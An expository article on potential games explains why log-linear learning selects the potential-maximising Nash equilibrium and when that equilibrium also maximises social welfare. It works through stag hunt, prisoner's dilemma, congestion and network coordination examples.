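# Which Nash Equilibrium Learning Dynamics Select: Potential Maximisers and Social Welfare

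## What is a potential game, and why does it matter which equilibrium is reached?

A potential game is a game in which a single function, the potential, captures every player's incentive to switch actions. When one player alone switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Examples include drivers choosing routes, users sharing the cost of a network and, in some simple models, firms competing in a market.

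A finite potential game always has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. It often has several, and the players may fare much better in one than in another. Log-linear learning, a well-studied noisy learning rule, settles in the long run on the equilibrium with the highest potential. Whether this equilibrium is good for the players depends on how the potential relates to their welfare, and the definition of a potential does not guarantee that higher potential means higher welfare.

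### Games, equilibria and welfare

Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* defines a game by its n players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payment, or payoff, to each player for every combination of strategies. Pure strategies are also called actions, and an action profile is a combination with one action per player. $u_i(a)$ denotes player i's payoff at profile a.

At a pure Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always has a reason to switch. Nash proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, in which players may randomise over their actions.

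The usual defence of Nash equilibrium is that a theory recommending anything else would undermine itself, because some player who knew the theory would prefer to deviate from its advice. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, points out that this defence seems to require a theory that makes one recommendation per game, which is awkward when a game has several equilibria. One response is to look for a principle by which rational players would choose among them. Another, which makes learning rules interesting, is to suppose that players adjust over time and ask where the adjustment ends up.

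We judge the end point by its social welfare, W, which is the sum of the players' payoffs unless a designer states some other objective, such as the area that a team of sensors covers.

### The potential

A function Φ of the action profile is an exact potential if, for every player i and every two profiles a and b that differ only in the action of player i,

$$\Phi(b) - \Phi(a) = u_i(b) - u_i(a).$$

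There are n payoff functions and only one Φ, so the condition is demanding and most games fail it.

*Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) defines a looser version, the weighted potential, in which each player's payoff change is a fixed positive multiple of the change in the function. The multiple may differ between players. An ordinal potential is looser still, since it only has to rise when the mover gains and fall when the mover loses, by any amount.

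An exact potential is unique up to an added constant. Any profile can be reached from any other by changing one player's action at a time, and the game's payoffs fix how much the potential changes at each step. Setting the potential's value at one profile therefore determines its value at every other. Since all exact potentials of a game have the same maximisers, Van Damme concludes that the potential maximisers form a well-defined refinement of Nash equilibrium, meaning a rule that keeps some equilibria and discards others. Ordinal potentials give no such rule, because a game can have two of them with different maximisers.

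The pure equilibria are the local maxima of Φ, where "local" means that only one player switches at a time. This is because a switch raises the player's own payoff exactly when it raises Φ. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so at least one of them maximises Φ, and that profile is a pure equilibrium.

The same reasoning shows that step-by-step improvement has to end. Suppose players take turns, each switching only when the switch raises their own payoff. Every switch raises Φ, so play never returns to a profile it has left, and it stops at a pure equilibrium. This is the finite improvement property. Yildiz bounds the length of the path by the number of profiles, which is more than a million with twenty players and two actions each. Play can actually be slow, too. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues show in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* that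 in their game even best-reply moves can go on for a time exponential in the number of players.

### A stag hunt

Improvement ends at an equilibrium, but a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, as a two-person stag hunt shows. The story comes from Rousseau. In the version in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, two hunters who go after stag together get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing.

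| Profile | Payoffs | Welfare W | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4 and 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Both hunt hare | 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 |
| One hunts stag, the other hare | 0 for stag, 3 for hare | 3 | 0 |

To fill in the last column, we set the potential to 0 when one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare. If the hare hunter switches to stag, their payoff rises from 3 to 4, so stag-stag has potential 1. If the stag hunter switches to hare instead, their payoff rises from 0 to 3, so hare-hare has potential 3.

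Both matched profiles are equilibria because neither hunter gains by switching alone. If the hunters start from a mismatch and improve one at a time, the first to move determines which equilibrium they reach. They end at stag-stag if the hare hunter moves first and at hare-hare if the stag hunter does. The potential is higher at hare-hare than at stag-stag (3 versus 1), but welfare is higher at stag-stag (8 versus 6).

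Suppose the hunters switch from stag to hare one at a time. The first to switch loses 1, and the partner loses 4. Welfare drops by 5, but the potential drops by only 1 because it counts only the loss of the hunter who switches. When the second hunter switches, that hunter gains 3 and the first hunter's payoff doesn't change, so welfare and the potential both rise by 3. Over the two moves, welfare falls by 2 and the potential rises by 2. The difference of 4 is the loss that the first hunter's switch caused the partner.

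The stag hunt also shows why the exact version of the potential matters. Whenever either hunter moves from a mismatch to an equilibrium, both welfare and that hunter's payoff rise, so welfare is an ordinal potential of this game, and it is highest at stag-stag. But which equilibrium maximises the exact potential depends on the size of each player's incentives, not just their direction.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

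The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named each equilibrium's advantage in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. Stag-stag is payoff-dominant, since it is better for everyone than the other equilibrium. Hare-hare is risk-dominant, which means roughly that players lose more by leaving it by mistake. For two players with two actions each, their measure multiplies the losses that the players would suffer by deviating alone. A hunter loses 1 by leaving stag-stag and 3 by leaving hare-hare, so the products are 1 and 9.

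Hunting stag is a best response only for a hunter who is at least three-quarters sure that the partner will hunt stag too. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects a payoff of 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so will hunt hare, as Skyrms notes.

Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless gave payoff dominance precedence, arguing that rational players can rely on collective rationality. Van Damme does not find their arguments compelling and cites Robert Aumann's objection that talking beforehand would not help. In Aumann's kind of stag hunt, a player who hunts hare gets more if the other hunts stag than if both hunt hare. Each player therefore wants the other to hunt stag, whatever they plan to do themselves, so a promise to hunt stag carries no information. The objection is weaker for the payoffs in the table, where a hare hunter gets 3 either way and has nothing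 to gain from deceit. In 1995, Harsanyi changed his mind and adopted risk dominance as the criterion.

In a symmetric game with two players, two actions and two such equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the potential maximiser. If we set the potential to 0 at the mismatched profiles, the potential at each equilibrium equals the loss to a player who deviates from it alone. These losses are 1 and 3 in this example.

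With more than two players, risk dominance and potential maximisation can select different equilibria. Van Damme considers n hunters who each get 1 if all of them hunt stag. A stag hunter gets 0 if anyone hunts hare, and a hare is worth x, between 0 and 1. If the hunters switch from hare to stag one at a time, each of the first n − 1 loses x and the last gains 1 − x. The potential therefore changes by 1 − nx, and it favours stag only if x is below 1/n. Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance, which is based on the players' expectations about one another, favours stag when (1 − x)^(n−1) is greater than x. For two hunters, both conditions reduce to x being below one half. For three hunters and a hare worth 0.35, risk dominance selects stag (0.65² is about 0.42) and the potential selects hare (three times 0.35 is more than 1).

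By that formula, the potential maximiser can be much worse for the players than another equilibrium. With ten hunters, a hare worth 0.11 is enough to make all-hare the potential maximiser, though each hunter would get about nine times as much if they all hunted the stag.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Computer scientists usually compare equilibria with the best outcome a central planner could impose. The price of anarchy does this for the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability does it for the best.

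Conventions for these ratios vary. For costs, one divides the equilibrium cost by the optimal cost, so both figures are at least 1 and higher is worse. For welfare, the ratio is commonly the share of the optimum that an equilibrium achieves, so both figures are at most 1 and lower is worse. Others invert the welfare ratio so that it is also at least 1, as Nisarg Shah does in course slides that use a stag hunt. In the stag hunt above, the price of anarchy is 6/8, or 0.75 (4/3 in Shah's convention), and the price of stability is 1. The mixed equilibrium, where each hunter hunts stag with probability three-quarters, also gives each of them 3 on average, so it does not change the price of anarchy.

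Anshelevich and colleagues give an example with costs. Suppose k users need to connect the same two points, and can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k, with the users of each link splitting its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1. So nobody has a reason to move, and the price of anarchy is k. The price of stability is 1, because everyone sharing the cheap link is also an equilibrium.

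They argue that the price of stability is the right measure where a protocol can propose a solution and users only have to accept it. Without such a proposal, it can be too optimistic. In the stag hunt, the price of stability shows no loss because the best equilibrium is socially optimal, yet the potential maximiser is the worst equilibrium. When players learn their way to an equilibrium, the relevant welfare is that of the equilibrium they reach, which may be anywhere from the worst to the best.

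In some games, selection does not help. Skyrms contrasts the stag hunt with a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1, so the potential is the number of defectors. Welfare is 6 minus that number, so the only equilibrium, mutual defection, maximises the potential and minimises welfare.

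### Two meanings of "efficient equilibrium"

Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, define an efficient equilibrium as one that maximises the potential. They justify this by arguing that the potential is a natural target when it is aligned with social welfare. The two are aligned in their two-by-two example, where the equilibrium with potential 4 has welfare (the sum of payoffs) of 7, and the equilibrium with potential 2 has welfare of 5.

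Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, call an equilibrium efficient if it maximises welfare. At one point they also give a weaker definition, under which no other equilibrium makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They warn that the potential need not measure welfare, so the equilibrium that log-linear learning selects may be quite inefficient in their sense. In the stag hunt, the efficient equilibrium is stag-stag by their definition but hare-hare by the other paper's. A theorem about convergence to "the efficient equilibrium" can therefore refer to different equilibria in the two papers.

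### Where potentials came from

The idea goes back to Robert Rosenthal, who in 1973 described what are now congestion games. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal wanted to prove that such games have pure equilibria, and did so with the function

$$\Phi(a) = \sum_{r} \sum_{x=1}^{n_r(a)} c_r(x),$$

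where $n_r(a)$ is the number of users of resource r and $c_r(x)$ is what each of them pays when there are x. Since these are costs, players move downhill and the potential minimiser takes the place of the maximiser.

The formula adds up costs as though the users of each resource had arrived one after another, each incurring the cost per user at that point. They all actually incur the final cost per user. If a road takes one minute for a single driver and two minutes each for a pair, the potential with both on it is 1 + 2 = 3, while their total travel time is 4. The potential leaves out the minute of delay that the second driver causes the first, the same kind of omission as in the stag hunt. This omission need not lead to a bad choice. On the two links of Anshelevich and colleagues, the potential is k times as large with everyone on the expensive link as with everyone on the cheap one, so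 its minimiser is the optimum.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned Rosenthal's device into a general theory in *Potential Games* (1996), and proved that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game. As Anshelevich and colleagues remark, neither Rosenthal nor Monderer and Shapley compare the quality of the equilibria with that of a central optimum. Monderer and Shapley did ask what firms in a market are jointly trying to maximise if they behave as though they were maximising a potential, but wrote that they had no answer.

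Two years earlier, Slade's *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (1994) had put the question in economic terms. A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if it were maximising social welfare. Slade worked out when a market with a few firms behaves as if it were maximising a "fictitious" objective.

A small case shows how odd that objective can be. Let two firms produce quantities x and y at no cost, and let the price be 12 − x − y. An exact potential is

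$$\Phi(x, y) = 12(x + y) - x^2 - y^2 - xy.$$

The firms' joint profit is the potential with 2xy in place of xy, because each firm's output lowers the other's revenue and the potential counts that effect only once. Joint profit is highest at a total output of 6. Joint profit plus consumers' gains is highest at 12, where the price falls to zero. The potential is highest at 8, and the market's only equilibrium is there, with each firm producing 4.

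## When does maximising the potential also maximise welfare?

When a player switches actions in an exact potential game, the potential changes by that player's gain, while welfare changes by that gain plus the total effect on the other players' payoffs. Whether the same action profile maximises both therefore depends on how players affect one another's payoffs, and these effects take a simple form in exact potential games.

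### The nonstrategic part of a payoff

Subtract the potential from player i's payoff and call the remainder $d_i$. When player i alone switches, the payoff and the potential change by the same amount, so the remainder does not change. It can depend only on $a_{-i}$, the actions of the other players. Every payoff in the game thus has the form

$$u_i(a) = \Phi(a) + d_i(a_{-i}).$$

The converse holds too, as Sandholm notes in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (1997). Any game with payoffs of this form has Φ as a potential, because $d_i$ drops out whenever player i compares two of their own actions. For that reason $d_i$ is called the nonstrategic part of the payoff. Adding up the payoffs of all n players gives

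$$W(a) = n\,\Phi(a) + \sum_i d_i(a_{-i}).$$

The first term is always largest at the potential maximiser, so any difference between the potential maximiser and the welfare maximiser must come from the second term, the sum of the nonstrategic parts.

The players' incentives do not limit that sum. For any profile a*, equilibrium or not, we can give each player a bonus B whenever all the others play their part in a*. Players cannot influence their own bonus, so the incentives, equilibria and potential do not change. At a*, all n players receive the bonus. At any other profile, at most one player does, and only if that player alone deviates from a*. If B is large enough, a* therefore maximises welfare.

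The players' incentives alone therefore don't determine which profile is best for them. A learning rule that responds only to payoff differences between a player's own actions, such as log-linear learning, can't be used to identify that profile either. Log-linear learning behaves identically in two games that differ only in their nonstrategic parts, even if it ends at the best equilibrium of one and the worst of the other.

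### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Monderer and Shapley's 1996 paper includes a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 6 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who faces a cooperator gets 9, and the cooperator gets 0. The potential is 0 if both cooperate, 3 if one defects and 4 if both defect.

Against a cooperator, a player gets 6 by cooperating (where the potential is 0) or 9 by defecting (where it is 3). Subtracting the potential from the payoff gives a nonstrategic part of 6 either way. Against a defector, the player gets 0 by cooperating (where the potential is 3) or 1 by defecting (where it is 4), so the nonstrategic part is −3.

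| Profile | Payoffs | 2Φ | Sum of nonstrategic parts | Welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 0 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 |
| One defects | 9 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 9 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 8 | −3 − 3 = −6 | 2 |

The potential and welfare rank the profiles in opposite orders. A player who defects gains at most 3 but lowers the partner's nonstrategic part by 9. If both players received the potential as their payoff, mutual defection would give them 4 each, the best outcome for both. Their incentives would not change, so the dilemma comes entirely from the nonstrategic parts.

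In the stag hunt of the previous section, the nonstrategic part of a hunter's payoff is 3 if the partner hunts stag and 0 if the partner hunts hare. A hare hunter gets 3 in either case, but this 3 is nonstrategic when the partner hunts stag and comes from the potential when the partner hunts hare. Twice the potential is 6 at hare-hare and 2 at stag-stag, while the nonstrategic parts sum to 0 at hare-hare and 6 at stag-stag. Welfare is the sum of the two, so it is higher at stag-stag by 2.

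If we replace that 3 with another number x, two stag hunters get 1 + x each, and a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets x. Hare-hare maximises the potential whatever x is. Welfare is 2 + 2x at stag-stag and 6 at hare-hare, so the potential maximiser has the higher welfare if x is below 2 and the lower welfare if x is above 2.

### Splitting a game into components

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that every finite game has a nonstrategic part, even if the game has no potential. The paper represents a game as a graph with one node per action profile. Each edge joins two profiles that differ in one player's action and is labelled with that player's gain from switching. These gains are enough to find the equilibria, but not to recover the payoffs.

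The gains on the edges split into two components. In the potential component, each gain equals the change in a single function, the potential. In the harmonic component, the gains leading into each profile balance those leading out of it. Matching pennies is purely harmonic because its four profiles form a ring, and at each profile one player gains by moving to the next. The part of the payoffs that does not affect the gains is nonstrategic. Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a potential, a harmonic and a nonstrategic component, and that the potential games are those with no harmonic component.

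The nonstrategic component is large. The space of games with two players and two actions each has eight dimensions, one for each payoff. The potential component accounts for three of them, the harmonic component for one and the nonstrategic component for four. If every player has h actions, the nonstrategic component accounts for 1/h of the dimensions, regardless of the number of players.

One example from Candogan and colleagues is a battle of the sexes, where two people want to go out together but prefer different venues. The players get 3 and 2 at the first venue, 2 and 3 at the second, and nothing if they go to different ones. A second version adds 1 to the first player's payoff whenever the second player chooses the first venue. The equilibria stay the same, but welfare rises from 5 to 6 at the first venue and remains 5 at the second. The potential is equal at the two equilibria in both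 versions, so it does not reflect this difference in welfare.

They also prove that, in any game with a pure equilibrium (as every potential game has), changing only the nonstrategic component can make the pure equilibria coincide with the Pareto-optimal profiles, those from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the stag hunt, this can be done by subtracting from each hunter's payoff the most that the hunter could get given the partner's action, which is 4 if the partner hunts stag and 3 if the partner hunts hare. Both hunters then get 0 at either equilibrium. At a mismatch, the hare hunter gets −1 and the stag hunter −3, so the gains from switching are still 1 and 3. The potential still favours hare-hare, but the hunters are now equally well off at both equilibria.

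Their nonstrategic component is the average of a player's payoffs over the player's own actions, holding the others' actions fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this gives 7.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector. Using averages makes the split unique and the three components orthogonal, which helps in finding the potential game closest to a given game. But the averages include some of the potential, so they differ from $d_i$ and cannot replace it in the formula for W.

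The averages also depend on how one lists the actions. Against a stag hunter, the average payoff is 3.5, but it drops to about 3.33 if hunting hare is listed twice under different names, while $d_i$ remains 3. *Decomposition of games* (2019) replaces the single decomposition with a class of them, partly to handle such duplicate actions, so that transforming a game before or after decomposing it gives the same result.

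### How closely potential and welfare can agree

Welfare W and the potential Φ agree most closely when W = cΦ + k, where c > 0 and k are constants. Any result about the potential then carries over to welfare. If a profile's potential is within ε of the maximum, its welfare is within cε of the maximum. The same holds for average potential and welfare when play is random. Averages matter because a noisy learning rule never settles permanently on one profile.

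A weaker requirement is that potential and welfare rank all profiles alike. Maddux and colleagues call roughly this condition alignment, requiring that increases in welfare go with increases in potential. The comparison has to cover all pairs of profiles. If it covered only switches by a single player, the stag hunt would meet the requirement, since welfare is an ordinal potential of that game.

In their two-by-two example from the previous section, the two rankings agree on all four profiles although the players' payoffs differ:

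| Actions | Payoffs | Potential Φ | Welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 5 and 2 | 4 | 7 |
| B and B | 1 and 4 | 2 | 5 |
| A and B | −1 and −2 | 0 | −3 |
| B and A | −5 and −4 | −6 | −9 |

The first player prefers the equilibrium A-A and the second prefers B-B, so neither is payoff-dominant.

Even when potential and welfare rank the profiles in the same order, the gaps between profiles can differ. The profile with A and B is 4 short of the highest potential but 10 short of the highest welfare. Two patterns of play can also have the same average potential but different average welfare. Play that is at A-A half the time and at the A-and-B profile the other half has an average potential of 2, the same as staying at B-B, but its average welfare is 2, compared with 5 at B-B. The convergence theorem of Maddux and colleagues, which guarantees an expected potential within ε of the maximum, therefore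 gives an equally direct guarantee about welfare only under the closest form of agreement.

The weakest requirement is that every potential maximiser also maximises welfare, which is enough for learning in the limit of vanishing noise. This requirement holds exactly when n times the maximiser's lead in potential over each other profile is at least that profile's advantage in the sum of nonstrategic parts. In the example, B-B trails by 2 in potential, which lowers its welfare by 4, while its advantage in the nonstrategic parts raises it by only 2. The agreement is fragile, because if the first player received a little over 2 more whenever the second played B, B-B would become the best profile for welfare, yet neither player would have any reason to act differently.

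A potential maximiser is always a pure equilibrium, so even this weakest agreement requires the social optimum to be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so the game's potential cannot agree with welfare in any of these senses. An optimum that is an equilibrium does not guarantee agreement, since stag-stag is both but does not maximise the potential.

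Even the best equilibrium can have lower welfare than the best profile. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the potential maximiser is the only equilibrium, and therefore the best one, but its welfare is 2 out of a possible 12. Closing that gap requires changing the incentives, whereas in the stag hunt a different learning rule might be enough.

### When everyone has the same payoff

When one player switches strategy, welfare changes by that player's gain plus the total change in the other players' payoffs. Any profile can be reached from any other through single switches, so W = cΦ + k holds exactly when the others' total change is always c − 1 times the switching player's gain. If players do not affect one another, c is 1. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 2, so c is −1.

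In an identical-interest game, all players have the same payoff function, which serves as the potential Φ. The nonstrategic parts are zero, and whatever one player gains by moving, each of the other n − 1 players gains too. Welfare is therefore W = nΦ, so maximising the potential also maximises welfare. There can still be several equilibria, and players who improve their payoffs one at a time may not reach the best one. For example, if two people get 2 each for meeting at one place, 1 each for meeting at another and nothing for missing each other, both meeting places are equilibria and the players can stop at the worse one.

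Identical-interest games also help explain why maximising the potential can fail to maximise welfare in other two-player games. Candogan and colleagues split any two-player game into an identical-interest game, where both players get the average of their two payoffs, and a zero-sum game, where each player gets the difference between their original payoff and that average. In the stag hunt, the average is 4 at stag-stag, 3 at hare-hare and 1.5 at a mismatch, so stag-stag maximises the potential of the identical-interest game. In the zero-sum game, both players get 0 when they match, while at a mismatch the stag hunter gets −1.5 and the hare hunter gets 1.5.

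Some zero-sum games have potentials, as Candogan and colleagues show with a game of this form. In this one, a player who switches from stag to hare always gains 1.5 and the partner loses 1.5, so the potential is 1.5 times the number of hare hunters. Adding the two potentials gives 4 at stag-stag, 6 at hare-hare and 3 at a mismatch, which is the stag hunt's potential shifted up by 3. In any two-player potential game, the potential is half of welfare plus the potential of a zero-sum game. Players in the zero-sum game gain only by taking from each other, and if this second term is large enough, it moves the maximum of the original game's potential away from the welfare optimum.

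### When partners on a link have the same payoff

Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, study agents on a network who each adopt one of two conventions, x or y. Each link gives both partners 1 + α if they both adopt x, where α > 0, 1 if they both adopt y, and 0 if they differ. An agent's payoff is the sum over its links.

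The potential Φ here is the sum over all links of what one partner gets. When an agent switches, only the payoffs on that agent's links change, so the potential changes by exactly the agent's gain. Welfare W counts each link twice, once for each partner, so W = 2Φ. The agent's neighbours therefore gain as much in total as the agent does.

Log-linear learning's stochastically stable profiles, which keep a positive long-run probability as the noise goes to zero, are therefore the welfare maximisers. Paarporn and colleagues stress that this holds for every network and every α, even if some agents can use only one convention. If all agents can choose freely, the optimum is for everyone to adopt x. Otherwise, the optimum depends on the network. Suppose α is one half and an agent who can use only y stands at the end of a line. If the rest of the line is two free agents, the potential is 2 if they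 adopt y and 1.5 if they adopt x. With four free agents, it is 4 if they adopt y and 4.5 if they adopt x. Welfare is twice the potential in each case, so the same convention maximises both.

Partners must receive the same payoff at every combination of actions on the link, including the combinations that nobody wants. The stag hunt fails this condition only when the partners choose different actions, in which case one gets 3 and the other 0.

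A more general decomposition shows why pairs give a factor of 2. In *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, Sandholm (2009) splits a game into component games, one for each set of "active" players, whose choices alone affect the payoffs in that component. The game has a potential exactly when the active players in each component share one payoff function, and the potential is the sum of these functions. If the other players get nothing from a component, its shared payoff function is counted once in the potential and m times in welfare, where m is the number of active players. So if every component has m active players, welfare is m times the potential.

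Potential and welfare can stop being proportional when a game mixes components of different sizes. Suppose two partners on a link get 10 each if both use a new technology, 7 each if both use an old one and nothing otherwise, and that the new one costs its user 2. Both partners are better off with the new technology, which gives them 8 each instead of 7. But the potential counts the link once and both private costs in full, so it is 10 − 4 = 6 for the new technology and 7 for the old. The nonstrategic part of each partner's payoff is the 2 that the other partner spends, which the potential subtracts even though it doesn't reduce this partner's payoff.

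### Large populations

When there are very many players, one can treat the population as a continuous mass in which no single player affects the totals. Sandholm's 1997 paper analyses potential games of this kind. Let $x_i$ be the mass of players using strategy i, and $F_i(x)$ the payoff to each of them. A potential is a function whose partial derivative with respect to each $x_i$ is $F_i$. If payoffs are smooth, such a function exists exactly when extra users of strategy i affect the payoff of strategy j as much as extra users of j affect the payoff of i.

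This symmetry alone does not align the potential with the aggregate payoff $\bar F(x) = \sum_i x_i F_i(x)$. Sandholm adds the condition that payoffs are homogeneous of some degree k, so that multiplying all the masses by a number λ multiplies every payoff by λ to the power k. The effect of a newcomer who uses strategy i is then

$$\frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial x_i} = F_i + \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = F_i + \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = (1 + k)\,F_i.$$

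The second step uses the symmetry, and the third uses Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The newcomer's effect on everyone else is k times the newcomer's own payoff, so the aggregate payoff is a fixed multiple of the potential, as in the finite games, with factor k + 1. If k is below −1, this factor is negative, and players who pursue their own payoffs lower the aggregate.

Two familiar kinds of game meet the condition. In the first, members of one population are paired at random to play a game that gives both partners the same payoff. Each strategy's expected payoff is then linear in the masses, so k is 1 and the aggregate is twice the potential, as on a network. The second kind is a congestion game in which a 1 per cent increase in use raises travel time by the same percentage on every road.

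Suppose, for example, that one road takes 2u hours and another takes u hours, where u is the share of drivers using that road. In equilibrium a third of the drivers take the first road, which also minimises total travel time. If the second road takes an extra half hour regardless of traffic, its travel time becomes less sensitive to traffic in percentage terms. Half the drivers then take the first road in equilibrium, but total time is lowest when five-twelfths do. The equilibrium total is about 2 per cent above the minimum. Losses can be much larger in other networks, and a toll can remove them.

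Sandholm's results cover any adjustment process in which better-paying strategies tend to grow. With homogeneous payoffs and k above −1, such a process never lowers the aggregate payoff. If it also never stalls while a better reply is available, the states that are stable against small disturbances are exactly the local maxima of the aggregate payoff. These may fall short of the global maximum. For example, suppose players get 2 for matching on one strategy, 1 for matching on another and nothing for a mismatch. A population that starts with less than a third of its members on the better strategy will drift to the worse one, and its aggregate payoff will settle at half the maximum. Sandholm's conditions guarantee the global optimum only if the equilibrium is unique, as it is in congestion games where travel times rise with traffic.

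Sandholm knew of no counterpart to these efficiency results for finite numbers of players, and an example with two drivers shows that the potential minimiser can be inefficient. Each driver's travel time is 2.1 minutes times the number of drivers on road A, or 1 minute times the number on road B, so a given percentage increase in traffic has the same percentage effect on travel time on both roads. If the drivers split up, their total travel time is 3.1 minutes, and so is the potential. If both take B, they need 2 minutes each, or 4 in total, but the potential is only 1 + 2 = 3. The potential minimiser therefore has the longer total travel time. Whenever travel times are proportional to traffic, twice the potential exceeds total travel time by the time the drivers would need if each had their chosen road to themselves. On a fixed set of roads, that excess grows in proportion to the number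 of drivers, while total travel time grows with its square, so the excess becomes negligible relative to total travel time in a large population.

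## Why does log-linear learning settle on the potential maximiser?

Players who switch only when they gain stop at the first equilibrium they reach. Under log-linear learning, they sometimes switch to a worse action too, so they eventually leave every equilibrium. In the long run, they spend a fixed share of their time at each action profile. Lawrence Blume showed in 1993 that in an exact potential game these shares depend only on the potential. Players spend more of their time at the potential maximiser as the noise in their choices decreases.

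### The rule

Play proceeds in rounds, and each round has three steps.

1. Chance picks one of the n players, each with probability 1/n.
2. That player, i, works out what each of their actions would pay against the others' current actions, $a_{-i}$.
3. Player i chooses action z with the probability below, and everyone else repeats their current action.

$$p_i(z \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i(z,\,a_{-i})}}{\sum_{y} e^{\beta u_i(y,\,a_{-i})}}$$

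At β = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random. As β grows, the choice approaches a best reply. In between, the odds of choosing one action over another are exp(β × the difference in their payoffs), so mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In the stag hunt with β = 1, a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 4 from stag and 3 from hare, and chooses stag with probability 73 per cent. If the partner hunts hare, the hunter gets nothing from stag and 3 from hare, and chooses hare with probability 95 per cent.

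The player needs no memory and makes no forecast. But they do need to know what actions they are not using would pay.

### The proof

Since the next profile depends only on the current one, play forms a Markov chain. Any profile can lead to any other within n rounds, because chance may pick the players one after another and each may choose the required action. The chain can also stay where it is. By a standard theorem, it therefore has exactly one stationary distribution π, and the probability of finding the players at profile a approaches π(a) wherever they started. The claim is that

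$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\beta \Phi(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{b} e^{\beta \Phi(b)}.$$

Take two profiles a and a' that differ only in player i's action. Play moves from a to a' if chance picks player i, who then chooses the action in a'. Write D for the denominator in player i's choice rule. It depends only on the others' actions, which are the same at a and a', so D is the same in both directions:

$$P(a \to a') = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{e^{\beta u_i(a')}}{D}, \qquad P(a' \to a) = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{e^{\beta u_i(a)}}{D}.$$

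We now check detailed balance, which requires play to pass from a to a' as often as it passes back:

$$\pi(a)\,P(a \to a') = \pi(a')\,P(a' \to a).$$

The factors n, Z and D cancel, and the two sides are equal if their exponents are equal:

$$\Phi(a) + u_i(a') = \Phi(a') + u_i(a).$$

This is the definition of an exact potential with its terms rearranged. If two profiles differ in more than one player's action, play never moves directly between them, so the flow is zero in both directions. Since every pair of profiles is in balance, as much probability enters each profile as leaves it. This keeps π the same from round to round, so it is the stationary distribution.

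To see what happens as the noise vanishes, compare any profile a with a potential maximiser a*:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(a^*)} = e^{-\beta\,(\Phi(a^*) - \Phi(a))}.$$

If a has a lower potential, this ratio goes to zero as β grows. So only potential maximisers are stochastically stable, and if there are several, the process spends equal time at each.

This argument does not involve welfare. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a game whose potential is the number of players who go upstairs. The potential determines how play evolves, but computing average welfare also requires the payoffs. Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game of this kind, with defecting in place of going upstairs. Each player defects with long-run probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), and welfare is 6 minus the number of defectors.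 Average welfare therefore falls from 5 when the players choose at random to 4 when they make no mistakes.

### Noise and welfare in the stag hunt

The stag hunt's potential is 3 at hare-hare, 1 at stag-stag and 0 at each of the two mismatches, so the long-run probabilities of these four outcomes are proportional to e^(3β), e^β, 1 and 1.

| β | Hare-hare | Stag-stag | Mismatches | Average welfare |
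|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 81% | 11% | 8% | 5.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.5% | 6.02 |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6 |

As β grows, average welfare rises above its limit of 6, the welfare at hare-hare, and then falls back towards it. Welfare is 2 higher at stag-stag than at hare-hare and 3 lower in a mismatch. Mismatches disappear faster than visits to stag-stag, so the average passes 6 at β = ln 3, or about 1.1, and peaks at about 6.03 near β = 1.5. After that, lowering the noise mainly reduces the time spent at stag-stag, the better equilibrium.

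These figures are a special case of a formula that Auletta and colleagues derive for all symmetric two-player coordination games. They prove that if the two equilibria have different payoffs, average welfare is at least that of the worse equilibrium once β is large enough. The guarantee is weak. In the stag hunt, log-linear learning selects the worse equilibrium, and average welfare never exceeds that equilibrium's welfare by more than 0.03.

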